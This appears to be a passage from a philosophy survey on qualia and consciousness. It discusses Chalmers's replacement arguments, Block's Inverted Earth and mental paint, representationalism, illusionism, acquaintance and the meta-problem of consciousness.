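Arguments about nations and inverted colours tend to end with each side reporting its intuitions. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to get further by asking what would happen at the stages between a person and her duplicate. The duplicates he considers share her organisation in enough detail to match everything she is disposed to do. Each part of the duplicate has as many possible states as the corresponding part of her brain, and the parts affect each other in the same pattern. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a duplicate made of silicon chips, called Robot, experiences nothing.

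Imagine a man at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that takes in the same signals and sends out the same ones. They replace its neighbour, then another, until no neurons are left. His brain's functional organisation never changes, so his behaviour doesn't either. But he started with vivid experiences and, if the assumption is right, ends with none.

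The experiences could vanish all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then switch off the whole scene, and surgeons could turn the scene on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because no known law of nature contains such a sudden jump and any particular point for it would be arbitrary.

Otherwise the experiences must fade. Joe, who is halfway along, sees pale pink where the original man saw bright red, hears a distant rumble where he heard a roaring crowd, and has only a mild twinge in his head. Joe still talks about the bright red uniforms and complains of the noise, and his judgments match his words. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers says that in every case we know of, conscious, rational and attentive people can judge their experiences fairly accurately. People lose experiences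 when they fall asleep, but what they can do changes too. He concludes that qualia wouldn't fade, and that Robot is therefore conscious.

John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that this horrified thought has nowhere to occur. The remaining neurons do exactly what they did before, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are having the thought.

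The fading qualia argument doesn't rule out inversion, since an inverted person needn't be wrong about how vivid or varied her colours are. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument. He supposes that the man sees red where his silicon duplicate sees blue, and he divides the replacement into ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so at least one step makes a noticeable difference. Surgeons build the silicon circuit for that step, put it in the man's head beside the neurons it would replace, and fit a switch between them. As they flip the switch, his experience of the apple on his desk changes back and forth between red and blue. He notices nothing, even though he is looking straight at the apple, because both circuits affect the rest of his brain in the same way.

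Chalmers finds the idea that qualia could "dance" like this even less plausible than the idea that they could fade. He adds that if they could, they might be dancing now, because the molecules in our neurons change constantly. He accepts that the argument has a few loopholes. For example, it can't rule out an inversion small enough to be made in ten unnoticeable steps, such as one between neighbouring shades of dark red.

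Chalmers can accept this conclusion and still believe that zombies are possible, because they need only be possible under some laws of nature, whereas the replacement argument is about the laws we have. Similarly, we can describe a world without relativity, and that doesn't count against Einstein's account of this one. The laws that Chalmers hopes to add to physics would therefore link experience to a system's organisation, not to what the system is made of. He calls this view "nonreductive functionalism". On this view, organisation is enough to produce experience, but it leaves open whether experience is anything more than organisation. If he is right, the nation with radios would also be conscious, because surgeons could replace neurons with people one at a time.

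### Is Joe really so implausible?

Chalmers remarks that if surgeons ever fitted his switch, the patient would report no change and come away convinced. Chalmers admits that this would not be proof. It would hardly be evidence, since the patient would say the same thing whether or not his qualia were changing.

A similar worry affects Joe. Chalmers's opponents already think that Robot says "bright red" while experiencing nothing, so they have no reason to trust the same words from a man who is half Robot. Chalmers relies on the rule that rational people can judge their own experiences accurately, but all the evidence for it comes from people with ordinary brains. Whether the rule also holds for a brain full of chips is close to the question in dispute.

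Some people with ordinary brains are also badly wrong about their own experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is normal. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports Block's 2023 reply that if Joe's introspection gets everything wrong, it is natural to say that something is wrong with Joe. Chalmers can deny this only by counting anything that functions normally as healthy, which Block says assumes that function is what matters. Mogensen agrees with Block, but still finds something bizarre about Joe and expects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument.

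Mogensen tries to avoid both the sudden jump and the fading. Suppose that admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it is no longer clear whether the statue is bronze, but it never becomes a statue of somebody else. If an experience is a pattern of *brain* activity, the same could happen to the man at the game. The pattern would stay the same while it became less and less clear that it was activity in a brain. At some stage it would be indeterminate whether he had his original vivid experience, but definite that he had no other, so he would never consciously see pale pink and call it bright red.

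For this reply to work, there must be borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept. Experience must also depend on activity across the brain as a whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first and leave a man who could still hear but was blind and didn't know it. Mogensen accepts that experience depends on the whole brain in this way, and defends the idea that no part of an experience could occur except as part of the whole. Neither assumption is absurd, but the reply needs both, which makes it harder to defend than it first appears.

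By 2010 Chalmers had changed his mind and thought his argument about fading was the stronger one. He may be right. Dennett's cases showed that noticing a change depends on memory, so a person whose apple had just turned blue might not notice because of how he remembered the red. The fading argument avoids this problem because Joe can be wrong about the colour he is looking at without having to remember anything.

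### Might biology matter?

Block returns to the question in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), where he distinguishes a role from whatever realises it. A wine glass is fragile if it breaks when someone knocks it over, and the arrangement of its molecules makes it break. Mental processes likewise have computational roles, which neurons and their chemistry carry out in us. According to a blog summary, *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block thinks many theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that the biology carrying out the computation is necessary too. He gives particular attention to the chemical signals that neurons use alongside electrical ones.

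An opponent might say that the chemistry is just more computation on a smaller scale. Block concedes that this is arguable, but replies that at some still smaller scale we must reach something that isn't computation, unless the physical world itself is made of information.

Chalmers's surgeons would remove the chemistry, so if Block's suggestion is right, the man at the game would lose his experiences at some point, and Block would have to say which of the strange outcomes he accepts. His criticisms suggest that he could accept the case of Joe. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes the view he is reconsidering as the claim that consciousness *may* depend on specific biological mechanisms, and the evidence so far supports nothing firmer. Every being that we are sure is conscious has both the organisation and the biology, so these cases can't show which of the two matters. The neuroscientist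 Anil Seth defends an intermediate position, "substrate flexibility", which allows for consciousness in some other materials without assuming that any material would do.

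## Are felt qualities properties of experience or of the things perceived?

Harman (1990), in *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, argues that we don't find qualities of our experience when we look inwards. Arguments that compare one being's experience with another's, such as those about silicon brains and inverted colours, seem to assume that we do. In Harman's example, Eloise sees a tree and experiences all the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, and none as features of her experience. He predicts that readers who look at a tree and try to attend to their experience instead will find only more features of the tree, including how it is related to the place they are looking from.

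Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because a person seems to look through her experience to the things it is about. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that when we try to introspect the sensation of blue, we see only the blue. He added, less famously, that we can distinguish the sensation if we look attentively enough and know there is something to look for. Hallucinations seem transparent too. If someone looks at a ripe tomato and hallucinates another beside it, both rednesses seem to be on tomatoes in front of her, though only one tomato is there.

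### From transparency to representation

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye use this observation to support representationalism. If the only qualities we find are ones that things have or seem to have, then perhaps an experience's phenomenal character consists in the experience representing those qualities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye compares phenomenal character to the meaning of a word, which isn't one of the word's own qualities even though the word has it.

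The theory also offers physicalists a solution to an old problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) illustrates with a man called Bertie. A flashbulb goes off and leaves him with a green after-image. Nothing in the room or in his head is green, so if he is experiencing a green thing, it seems that the thing can't be physical. Representationalists answer that Bertie's experience mistakenly represents a green blob in the room. No green thing has to exist for this to happen, just as no winged horse has to exist for people to think about Pegasus. In *Chris Hill's Consciousness*, a paper for a 2011 symposium, Dretske wrote that only a representational theory holds out some promise of solving the hard problems of consciousness.

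Representing red can't be enough for experiencing it, because the word "rouge" on a blackboard represents red and the blackboard experiences nothing. Tye therefore adds two conditions. The content must be nonconceptual, which explains why a telescope can look much the same to an adult who recognises it and a child who doesn't. It must also be "poised" to make a direct difference to what the person believes and wants. This second condition is close to Block's access consciousness, so if Tye is right, every experience involves something very like access.

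John Campbell, a direct realist, holds that what it is like to look around a room is constituted by the room itself, including its objects and their colours. On this view, a tomato's redness is part of the experience of seeing it. When someone hallucinates a tomato, there is no tomato to be part of the experience, so direct realists have to deny that the hallucination has the same phenomenal character as seeing a tomato. Representationalists can say the two have the same character, because both represent a tomato.

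### Mental paint

Harman's observation establishes representationalism only if we also assume that, if an experience had any further felt properties, introspection would reveal them as such. Block denies this assumption. He argues that we know by introspection what it is like to see blue. If what it is like is a non-representational property, then we are aware of that property even if we don't recognize it as non-representational, just as someone can see a whale without seeing that it is a mammal. Block concludes that introspection doesn't settle the question and that we need a theory.

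Block calls the properties he believes in "mental paint", a phrase Harman had used for something Harman thought did not exist. In a picture of a red barn, red pigment represents the red of the barn. Mental paint is whatever has the same role in an experience, though nothing in the head has to be red. In *Attention and Mental Paint* (2010), Block claims only that neither the things we perceive nor the way we represent them accounts for mental paint, and he doesn't insist that it is intrinsic.

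Block's reply to Harman seems right, but it gives us no reason to believe in mental paint. For that he needs cases in which phenomenal character varies without representational content, or the reverse. Blurred vision is one candidate. A film looks blurry if you take off your glasses, and it also looks blurry if the projector is out of focus. The blur could be the same at every point, but the two experiences feel different. Tye answers that their contents differ. When the projector is out of focus, your experience represents the edges on the screen as fuzzy and as lying in particular places. Without your glasses, it represents less about where the edges are.

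Pain is harder for representationalists. A pain plausibly represents a disturbance in some part of the body, even in a leg the person no longer has. But patients on morphine can still feel the throbbing of a pain that has stopped being awful. William Lycan, a representationalist, explains the awfulness by what the pain does, such as distracting the person and making her want it to stop. He thereby concedes that there is more to how a pain feels than representing a disturbance, but he adds a causal role, not mental paint.

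### Inverted Earth

In 1990 Block described a case in which, he argued, content changes and the feel stays the same. It has four stages:

1. **The planet.** On Inverted Earth everything has the complementary colour to its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The colour words are swapped too. Block notes that if you wanted yellow paint from there, you would have to order "blue".
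2. **The lenses and the move.** Scientists drug a woman, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, change the pigments of her body and leave her in her counterpart's bed on Inverted Earth. When she wakes, the lenses cancel out the swapped colours. The yellow sky looks to her just as the blue sky did at home, and she notices nothing.
3. **The slow change.** At first she is wrong about the sky, because she thinks it is blue. But as the years pass she becomes a member of the local community, and by "blue" she comes to mean what her neighbours mean, which is yellow. The visual state that blue things used to produce in her is now the one that yellow things normally produce. Block thinks that it therefore comes to represent yellow.
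4. **The constant feel.** All this time, the sky has looked the same to her.

Her experience of the sky now represents the opposite colour but feels as it always did. If Block has described the case correctly, how an experience feels can't be the same thing as what it represents. In an ordinary inverted spectrum, by contrast, the experiences feel different but represent the same colour. Block thinks Inverted Earth is the stronger case because tomatoes never look strange to the woman, so nobody can object that getting used to them would change how they look.

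Block gives two reasons to think that the feel is constant. One is that she notices no difference when she wakes up. But the content of her experiences is supposed to change over the following years, and Dennett's example of the coffee tasters shows how hard it is to rule out a slow change by memory. Block's other reason is that her brain could be an exact duplicate of the brain of a twin who stayed at home, and he holds that identical brains produce identical qualia. Dretske rejects this principle. He thinks that what an experience is like can depend on the person's surroundings, so the twins could differ in what they feel even if their brains were identical. His view is consistent, but many philosophers find it very hard to accept.

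Another reply is that the content of her experiences never changes. What a visual state represents might depend on what it evolved to detect, not on what causes it now. Humans evolved on Earth, where the state she is in had the function of detecting blue. Her experience would then still represent blue, and it would feel the same because its content had stayed the same.

On this account, she misperceives the colour of nearly everything for the rest of her life. When she says in the local language that the sky is "blue", she may be saying truly that it is yellow, even though it looks blue, in our sense, to her. Fiona Macpherson argues that Inverted Earth is a bigger problem than people had thought for philosophers who hold that both thoughts and experiences get their content from outside the head.

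The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises another problem for the appeal to evolution. Lightning strikes a log in a swamp, and by coincidence the chemicals form a molecule-for-molecule replica of a living person. Swampman has no ancestors, so none of his states evolved to do anything. If representation requires a biological purpose, his states represent nothing, and if experience is representation, he experiences nothing. In a 1998 review of Tye, excerpted on PhilPeople, Block imagines that Swampman has a child. He allows that reasonable people can disagree about whether Swampman's states represent anything, but he expects them to accept that Swampchild has experiences, for instance when the child seems to be thinking in words.

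Swampman is hypothetical, and a representationalist could accept that he feels nothing. But then whether he is in pain when he burns his hand depends on events millions of years ago that make no difference to what is happening in his body now. A theory that ties content to present causes avoids this result, but Inverted Earth is then a problem again. Chalmers instead proposes a kind of content that depends only on what is inside the person. The traveller and her twin could share that content, even though their experiences also represent different colours in the outside world.

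### The patch that looks different

Block's 2010 argument relies on laboratory experiments rather than thought experiments. In 2004 Marisa Carrasco and her colleagues asked people to keep their eyes on a point in the middle of a screen. A dot flashed on the left, on the right or in the centre. They told people to ignore it, but a dot on one side automatically draws attention there. Two small striped patches then appeared, one on each side, too briefly for anyone to move their eyes. Participants reported which way the stripes tilted in the patch with the higher contrast, meaning the bigger difference between light and dark.

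Attending to a patch made it look higher in contrast, so that a patch with 22% contrast looked equal to an unattended one with 28%. Later experiments found similar effects on apparent gap size, flicker rate and colour saturation, but not on hue.

Two results suggest that participants weren't merely favouring the side where the dot appeared. The effect was just as large when they had to pick the patch with the *lower* contrast, although a bias towards the dot would have reversed it. It also vanished when the delay between dot and patches rose from 53 to 500 milliseconds, by which time this kind of attention has faded. A further test used an after-effect in which staring at tilted stripes makes upright ones look tilted the other way. Attending to stripes with 70% contrast strengthened this after-effect as much as raising their contrast by 11 to 14 points. Block admits that part of the effect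 may be unconscious when the patches appear so briefly, but he says that readers can experience it themselves with patches printed on a page.

The 22% patch therefore looks different depending on where a person attends, though neither the patch nor her eyes have moved. A representationalist can say that her experience represents a different contrast in each case. But the patch has only one contrast, so it seems at least one of the experiences must be an illusion.

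Block argues that neither the attended nor the unattended patch's appearance is an illusion. Suppose only the attended patch looked as it really is. If accuracy required a fixed amount of attention, a person talking on the phone might see nothing accurately. If it required *more* attention than other places get, tiny differences in attention would separate accurate perception from illusion, because attention spreads unevenly over much of the visual field. This shows that there is no sharp border between the two, but a representationalist may not need one. Error can come in degrees, as when a kitchen scale is a few grams out by an amount that varies with the temperature. The representationalist must still explain which distribution of attention makes perception accurate.

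She could also say that both experiences are accurate because both are vague. Perhaps the patch looks to have somewhere between 16% and 28% contrast when she attends to the centre, and between 22% and 34% when she attends to the patch. Both ranges include the true figure. Block accepts that the content may be vague in this way, but he doesn't accept that this vagueness explains how the patch looks. People can detect a difference of about two percentage points at this level of contrast, so a range of twelve points covers several distinguishable looks. He compares it to saying that something looks "rectangular or triangular or circular", which isn't one way for a thing to look.

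This argument is more modest than Inverted Earth. Block says he has found only a feel that is more definite than the content supposed to determine it, not two experiences with the same content and different feels. Stazicker (2011), in *Attention and the Indeterminacy of Visual Experience*, replies that visual experience is less definite than Block assumes, and that attention lets us see more definite properties. The readers who took a mostly scrambled page for normal text give this reply some support, since they thought they saw far more detail than they did. Block, in *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision*, answers that if the feel depended on representation, unattended peripheral vision would have to represent things less precisely than attended central vision, and he cites evidence that it does not.

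*Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* argues that the 2010 dilemma arises for anyone who accepts that attention alters appearances. This seems to be a serious problem for Block. If the same patch looks to have two different contrasts, a believer in mental paint also has to say whether one of the looks is wrong. Block's own answer uses the vague contents that he offers to the representationalist.

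Others question the data, though Watzl, in *Can Representationism Explain How Attention Affects Appearances?*, thinks that Carrasco and Block have answered the doubts. Beck and Schneider argue in *Attention and Mental Primer* that attention makes a patch more salient without making its contrast look any higher. If they are right, Block's argument fails, but representationalists still have to explain salience, which Beck and Schneider regard as closely related to mental paint.

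### Denying qualia without illusionism

Tye rejects non-representational qualia but accepts phenomenal character, so he is not an illusionist. Representationalism and illusionism are easy to confuse because both allow that something can seem to have a quality it lacks. For Tye, someone who hallucinates a tomato is wrong about the world, since nothing red is in front of her, but her experience really does have phenomenal character. For Frankish, she would be wrong about her experience if she thought it had phenomenal character, even if the tomato were real.

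Representationalists use the word "qualia" in different ways. Some use it for the qualities that an experience represents, such as redness, which makes qualia properties of tomatoes, if of anything. Others use it for the experience's property of *representing* redness, which makes qualia properties of experiences. Sydney Shoemaker, in *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, agrees with Harman, Dretske and Tye that phenomenal character is a matter of representational content, but he keeps the word "qualia" and thinks that inverted qualia are possible.

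Someone can accept that phenomenal character is representational without being a physicalist. Chalmers accepts a version of this view but denies, as in his reply to Jackson, that we can explain this kind of representation without mentioning experience.

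## Could we be wrong that experience has a felt quality?

Illusionists think that people are wrong when they take their experiences to have phenomenal character. Many philosophers reply that no such mistake is possible. A tomato can seem to be there when it isn't, because the tomato is distinct from the way it looks. But these philosophers say that pain is not distinct from the way it feels, so someone who seems to feel pain does feel pain.

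Kammerer, in *The illusion of conscious experience*, finds this idea in Saul Kripke and John Searle, who held that appearance and reality are the same in the case of consciousness. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, quotes a lecture in which Galen Strawson criticized the denial of consciousness as "the most remarkable episode in the whole history of ideas". Martine Nida-Rümelin doubts that anyone manages to deny consciousness. She thinks illusionists mistakenly believe they are denying it because they have a distorted idea of what it is.

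The objection has swayed at least one theorist on Frankish's side. Frankish uses Nicholas Humphrey's account of why the illusion evolved, but Humphrey later asked how anyone could be experiencing a feel that "doesn't exist". He gave up the name "illusionist" and called his view "surrealist". Frankish suspects that Humphrey hasn't changed his mind very much. When Humphrey insists that feels are real, he mostly defends the reality of our reactions to a stimulus, which no illusionist denies.

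### What "seeming" means

A person who says "it seems the shop has closed down" is usually telling us what she is inclined to believe, not describing an experience. Illusionists think experience seems to have phenomenal character in the same sense. On their view, when someone seems to feel pain, her brain disposes her to judge that her state has a certain feel, and she could have that disposition even if nothing had that feel.

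Chalmers rejects illusionism but accepts this reply. Most of us think we see a whole scene in detail, and he thinks we are wrong. The mistake is just a false judgement and doesn't require an extra experience of detail at the edges of the scene. An illusionist can say the same about every experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites his article for the objection that the illusion would itself be an experience, but he discusses that objection in the article only to reject it.

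Illusionism needs a deeper kind of error than the ordinary mistakes people make about their feelings. Kammerer discusses a story about a student who is joining a fraternity. The other members blindfold him and tell him that a razor is about to cut his throat. He feels something on his neck and judges that he is in pain, then realises that he is only feeling cold, because they have used an icicle. We can easily accept that he misjudged his sensation. Illusionists need a case in which everything appeared to him exactly as if he were in pain, although he wasn't, and that is much harder to imagine.

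An illusionist can treat seeming as a disposition to judge without begging the question when she is answering the charge that her view is incoherent, because she then needs only a consistent account of what the illusion could be. She would beg the question if she used this account as evidence for illusionism, since her opponents think there is more to seeming to be in pain than being inclined to judge that one is. Her opponents have the same difficulty when they claim that nobody can seem to feel pain without feeling it. If "seeming to feel pain" means having a painful experience, the claim is obviously true, but an illusionist will deny that anyone seems to feel pain in that sense. If it means being disposed to judge that one feels pain, the claim is no longer obvious.

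In a different reply, Derk Pereboom accepts that the illusion of a painful feel seems to have a feel of its own, but suggests that this is a second illusion, in which we misrepresent how we represent our experiences. This needn't lead to an endless series of illusions, because people don't go on introspecting their introspections for ever. Frankish thinks the proposal is coherent but wonders why representing an experience should feel like the experience.

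### Does anyone feel pain?

Chalmers thinks illusionism is coherent but false. He models his argument on G. E. Moore, who held up his hands as proof that the external world exists:

1. There are times when people feel pain.
2. Nobody would ever feel pain if strong illusionism were true.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Frankish would reject the second step, since he says that people do feel pain and identifies the pain with a pattern of reactions. Chalmers thinks illusionists should reject the first step instead, as he says Dennett did in 1978. In his view, when we find it obvious that we feel pain, we have in mind the way it hurts, not a pattern of reactions. An illusionist who admits that people feel pain in this sense faces the hard problem again. Chalmers seems right that illusionism is no less surprising if it keeps the words "feel pain".

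An illusionist can answer that she would expect people to find the first step obvious even if it were false. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds this obvious. Frankish thinks such appeals beg the question. In his view, we have to explain what we call "conscious experience" while leaving open whether it has phenomenal character or only seems to.

Chalmers concedes that the illusionist's side of this exchange is more interesting, but his own side isn't unreasonable. If he is right about pain, each of us has excellent evidence for the first step, but we can't show it to anyone else, and he can't use it to persuade someone who doubts that it exists.

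### Acquaintance

Realists often say that we are *acquainted* with our own experience, which means that we know it by having it, rather than by making a judgement that could be wrong. Katalin Balog offers one way to make sense of this, with an account of how a pain can be part of a thought about that pain. Balog (2023) now argues in *The Abolition of Phenomena* that acquaintance refutes illusionism without any help from science.

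Balog asks the illusionist to state illusionism in the first person, as "I am aware of what appears to be *q* but *q* doesn't exist", where *q* is an experience. She argues that a person can think "what appears to be *q*" only by attending to something that appears to be *q*, so there must be an experience that appears that way. Since appearance and reality are the same for experience, that experience is *q*. She compares this to Descartes's argument that a thinker can't be wrong that she is thinking. When Balog reflects on her thought that new intelligent species might come into being, her awareness contains that thought, so she can't really be thinking about maple syrup instead.

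If Balog is right that such thoughts contain their objects, we can't be wrong that there is *something* we are thinking about. But Frankish agrees that there is. He and Balog are both physicalists, and both can say that the thought contains a brain state. They disagree about whether that state has phenomenal character, and containment doesn't settle this. To settle it, Balog relies on the premise that appearance and reality are the same, which illusionists reject.

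Frankish also complains that nobody has explained acquaintance. He raises this objection against Jesse Prinz, who suggests that a conscious brain state reveals itself to us simply by being accessible to the rest of the mind. Frankish can see how such a state could give us information about the thing it represents. But brain states affect our thinking through what they represent, so he doesn't see how an intrinsic quality that nothing represents could affect what we think. A dualist could deny that everything in the mind works this way, but the objection is a serious problem for physicalists who believe in acquaintance. The lack of an explanation doesn't prove that there is no acquaintance, because people knew they could remember things long before anyone had a theory of memory.

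Dennett tried to show that realists don't know what they are claiming to know. In change blindness experiments, people look at a picture in which a patch keeps changing colour, with a brief blank between versions, and they can fail to notice the change for some time. Dennett asked realists what had been happening to their qualia before they noticed. If the qualia were changing, people are poor authorities on their own qualia. If the qualia changed only when people noticed, they seem to be products of judgement. Balog can accept that the qualia were changing all along, because she claims certainty only about an experience that someone is attending to at that moment. This certainty covers much less of experience than most people would expect.

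Balog's strong counterargument asks how we got the idea of how pain feels if nothing has ever had such a feel. People could invent unicorns because they already had the ideas of a horse and a horn, but the idea of how pain feels doesn't seem to have parts like that. Either our concept refers to a property nobody has ever encountered, which would be a miracle, or it refers to nothing and is "mental junk".

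Frankish admits that this is a major challenge. He suspects that the concept has hidden parts, and cites people with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains but are not distressed by them. Their case suggests that our usual concept of pain has an emotional part that theirs may lack. But it doesn't explain what these patients are recognising, or how anyone could get a concept of that without having felt it.

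Some illusionists argue directly against realism. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, separates an experience from the subject's awareness of it, distinguishes four ways realists might understand the two, and argues that realism, not illusionism, is incoherent.

### Why do we say there is a hard problem?

Whoever is right, people say that consciousness is hard to explain. Chalmers calls the task of explaining why they say this the "meta-problem". He counts it among the easy problems, because talking and judging are functions that a mechanism could perform. He wants an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness or anything equivalent. "We say that experience is mysterious because we notice that it is" may be true, but it refers to experience and so brings in the hard problem.

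It isn't clear how widespread the supposed illusion is. Chalmers cites a 2018 study in which Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found that people think science will have more trouble explaining phenomena connected to subjective experience. Pete Mandik, who like Frankish doesn't believe in phenomenal properties, objects that hardly anyone outside a philosophy department finds their experiences inexplicable, so there is no widespread illusion to explain. Frankish replies that people may need a little training to fall for an illusion. For example, the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, misleads only people who already have some idea of probability.

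David Armstrong offered an early explanation of why experiences seem non-physical. In a stage trick, a cloth hides a woman's head, and because the audience doesn't see a head, she seems to have none. Armstrong thought we make the same mistake about consciousness. When we introspect, we aren't aware that our experiences are brain processes, so it seems to us that they are not. Chalmers objects that being unaware that something is physical doesn't usually make it seem non-physical. He may have no idea how the processes on his computer work, but they don't seem non-physical to him.

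Pereboom and others have a more promising idea, based on an analogy with colour. Our visual system needs to track which surfaces affect it in the same way, but it has no information about their physics. An efficient solution is to represent each surface as having a simple quality, such as redness, whether or not anything has that quality. Introspection needs to track states of the brain in a similar way, and it might use the same solution. We would then believe that our experiences have simple qualities that nothing physical could have.

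Chalmers points out that this suits a view on which experiences seem to have qualities of their own. Many philosophers now think that when we experience green, we seem to be aware only of the colour, not of any quality of the experience itself. On their view, we would need to explain why the awareness seems special. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano suggests that the brain controls its attention using a rough model of it. The model leaves out the mechanism and represents attention as a kind of private mental grasp of things, which we then report as awareness. Chalmers would have the brain model perception in general, because we also seem to be aware of things we are not attending to.

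Chalmers tests all these ideas by asking whether they would also apply to beliefs. We know what we believe without seeing how the brain stores it, and a simple model of believing would be as useful as a simple model of seeing. Yet few people find it mysterious that they believe Paris is in France. His best guess is that we have a sense of being acquainted with our experiences but not with our beliefs. Balog and Frankish disagree about acquaintance. Balog can say that we have this sense because we *are* acquainted with experience, while an illusionist like Frankish still has to explain where it comes from.

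White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, expects little help from this research. He argues that every major position can explain in its own way why people say what they say, and that we have no way to tell which explanation is correct.

### From explaining a belief to rejecting it

Illusionists hope for more. Frankish compared belief in phenomenal character to a belief in UFOs that we can explain without any UFOs. Chalmers turns that thought into an explicit argument:

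1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and others have used the same pattern against belief in God. If we can explain why people believe in gods without supposing that any exist, believers would be right only by luck. An unjustified belief may still be true, so the argument doesn't quite establish illusionism, but someone who accepted the argument would have no reason left to reject illusionism.

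Chalmers has three replies, two of which are close to what he says about his zombie twin. One is that experience is part of our beliefs about it, so explaining our words and inclinations doesn't fully explain those beliefs. The other is that our acquaintance with experience justifies those beliefs, whatever caused them. Both replies assume that there is experience for us to be acquainted with, so they show that a realist's position is consistent but won't persuade anyone who is undecided.

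In his third reply, which doesn't have this weakness, he asks what "independent" means. A physicist could in principle explain why you believe there is a table in the room by describing particles, without mentioning a table. You would still have reason to believe in the table, because those particles make it up and it causes your belief. Similarly, an explanation of our beliefs about consciousness doesn't debunk them just by leaving consciousness out. It would have to show that consciousness neither causes nor makes up any part of the process, and a solution to the meta-problem wouldn't show that by itself.

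Whether Chalmers can use this reply depends on which theory of consciousness he accepts. A physicalist who identifies experiences with brain processes can use it easily. But on one of the views Chalmers takes seriously, experiences are non-physical and have no physical effects. In that case the pain of a burn plays no part in making anyone say "that hurts", and the comparison with the table fails. On this view he can still say that his *beliefs* about pain are justified, but consciousness did not cause anything he has said or written about it.

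Chalmers therefore considers a second argument, about coincidence. If something other than consciousness explains why we are inclined to say that we are conscious, then we could be right only by luck, and that much luck is hard to believe in. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point more bluntly in 2008. He described an "outer Chalmers", the physical part of Chalmers that types the papers, and said that on Chalmers's theory those papers "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle".

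Laws of nature that link brain processes to experiences could make what we say about our experiences reliably match what we feel. But Chalmers admits that it would then seem lucky that we have these laws. Under different laws, people might have said all the same things but felt nothing, or felt pleasure whenever they complained of pain. He thinks his side should look for a view on which consciousness carries out the processes behind our reports, as neurons carry out a computation. He mentions Hedda Hassel Mørch's proposal that experiences are by nature causal powers. On a strong version of this proposal, only consciousness could carry out those processes.

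The coincidence argument is the more damaging of the two, but it counts mainly against views on which experience has no effects. Illusionists can avoid it, and so can anyone who accepts that experiences affect what we say.

### Why would this illusion be so hard to accept?

Once we have measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, we accept that they are the same length, even though one still looks longer. Most people can't accept in the same way that phenomenal character is an illusion. Kammerer calls the task of explaining this difference the "illusion meta-problem", and he thinks it is the biggest problem for illusionists. The strength of our conviction doesn't fully explain the difference. Kammerer is completely sure that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. When he tries to imagine that he only seems to have an experience of red, he hardly knows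 what to imagine.

He suggests that introspection relies on an innate theory of mind, which we also use to understand other people and can't switch off. We could state its main assumptions like this:

1. Things can appear to a person to be a certain way, correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear to her because something affects her inwardly, and these inner states are her experiences.
3. What appears to her is whatever her inner state resembles as closely as any such state could.
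4. An experience *of* something is the inner state that makes that thing appear.

According to the innate theory, when it appears to Julie that there is a red rose in front of her, she is in the inner state that most resembles a red rose being there. She could be in that state with no rose in the room, so we easily understand how she could be wrong. If it appears to her that she is *having an experience* of a red rose, she must be in the inner state that most resembles that experience. But nothing resembles an experience as much as the experience itself, so she must be having it. Anyone who thinks with this theory will therefore find it contradictory that a person could seem to have an experience without having one.

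Kammerer thinks that nothing in us resembles roses in this way, and that the theory is as wrong as our everyday physics, according to which vacuum cleaners work by a force of suction. The contradiction disappears if we define seeming as a disposition to believe something, which persists whatever else we learn. But we can't stop using the innate idea of seeming when we introspect, so illusionism keeps sounding absurd. Closer To Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism* still attributes to him the view that our introspective concepts come from a naive theory of mind.

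Kammerer's proposal would explain why so many philosophers find the objection about seeming decisive. He says he has no direct evidence for it and wants only to show how resistance to illusionism *could* arise. Versions of the third assumption appear in the history of philosophy, from Aristotle to Epicurus, which gives it some independent support. A realist could also accept the whole account of our innate theory and add that the theory's conclusion about experience happens to be true. Kammerer notes that his account of these concepts doesn't imply illusionism.

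Chalmers raised a different problem for an earlier version of this explanation. It depends on how we understand words such as "illusion" and "appear", but people are just as unwilling to accept the statement that nobody has any conscious experiences, which doesn't contain those words. Kammerer's newer version doesn't fully avoid this problem. He says that once we define "appear" in his way, illusionism about experience is no stranger than the view that objects don't really have the simple colours we see. Yet many students readily accept that view about colour, while very few accept that their headaches don't hurt.

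If Kammerer is right, even a convinced illusionist will always have the impression that her experiences have phenomenal character. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, warns more generally that consciousness might still seem mysterious after scientists have a theory of it. We therefore can't expect the impression to fade if illusionists are right, and its persistence is not good evidence that they are wrong.

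## Can qualia be defined in terms all sides accept?

If realists and illusionists agreed on a definition, they could be sure they were disagreeing about the same thing. Schwitzgebel offers one in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, a 2016 commentary on Frankish. He is a realist, but he wants his definition to commit nobody to dualism, privacy or infallible introspection. He begins by explaining why the usual kinds of definition fail.

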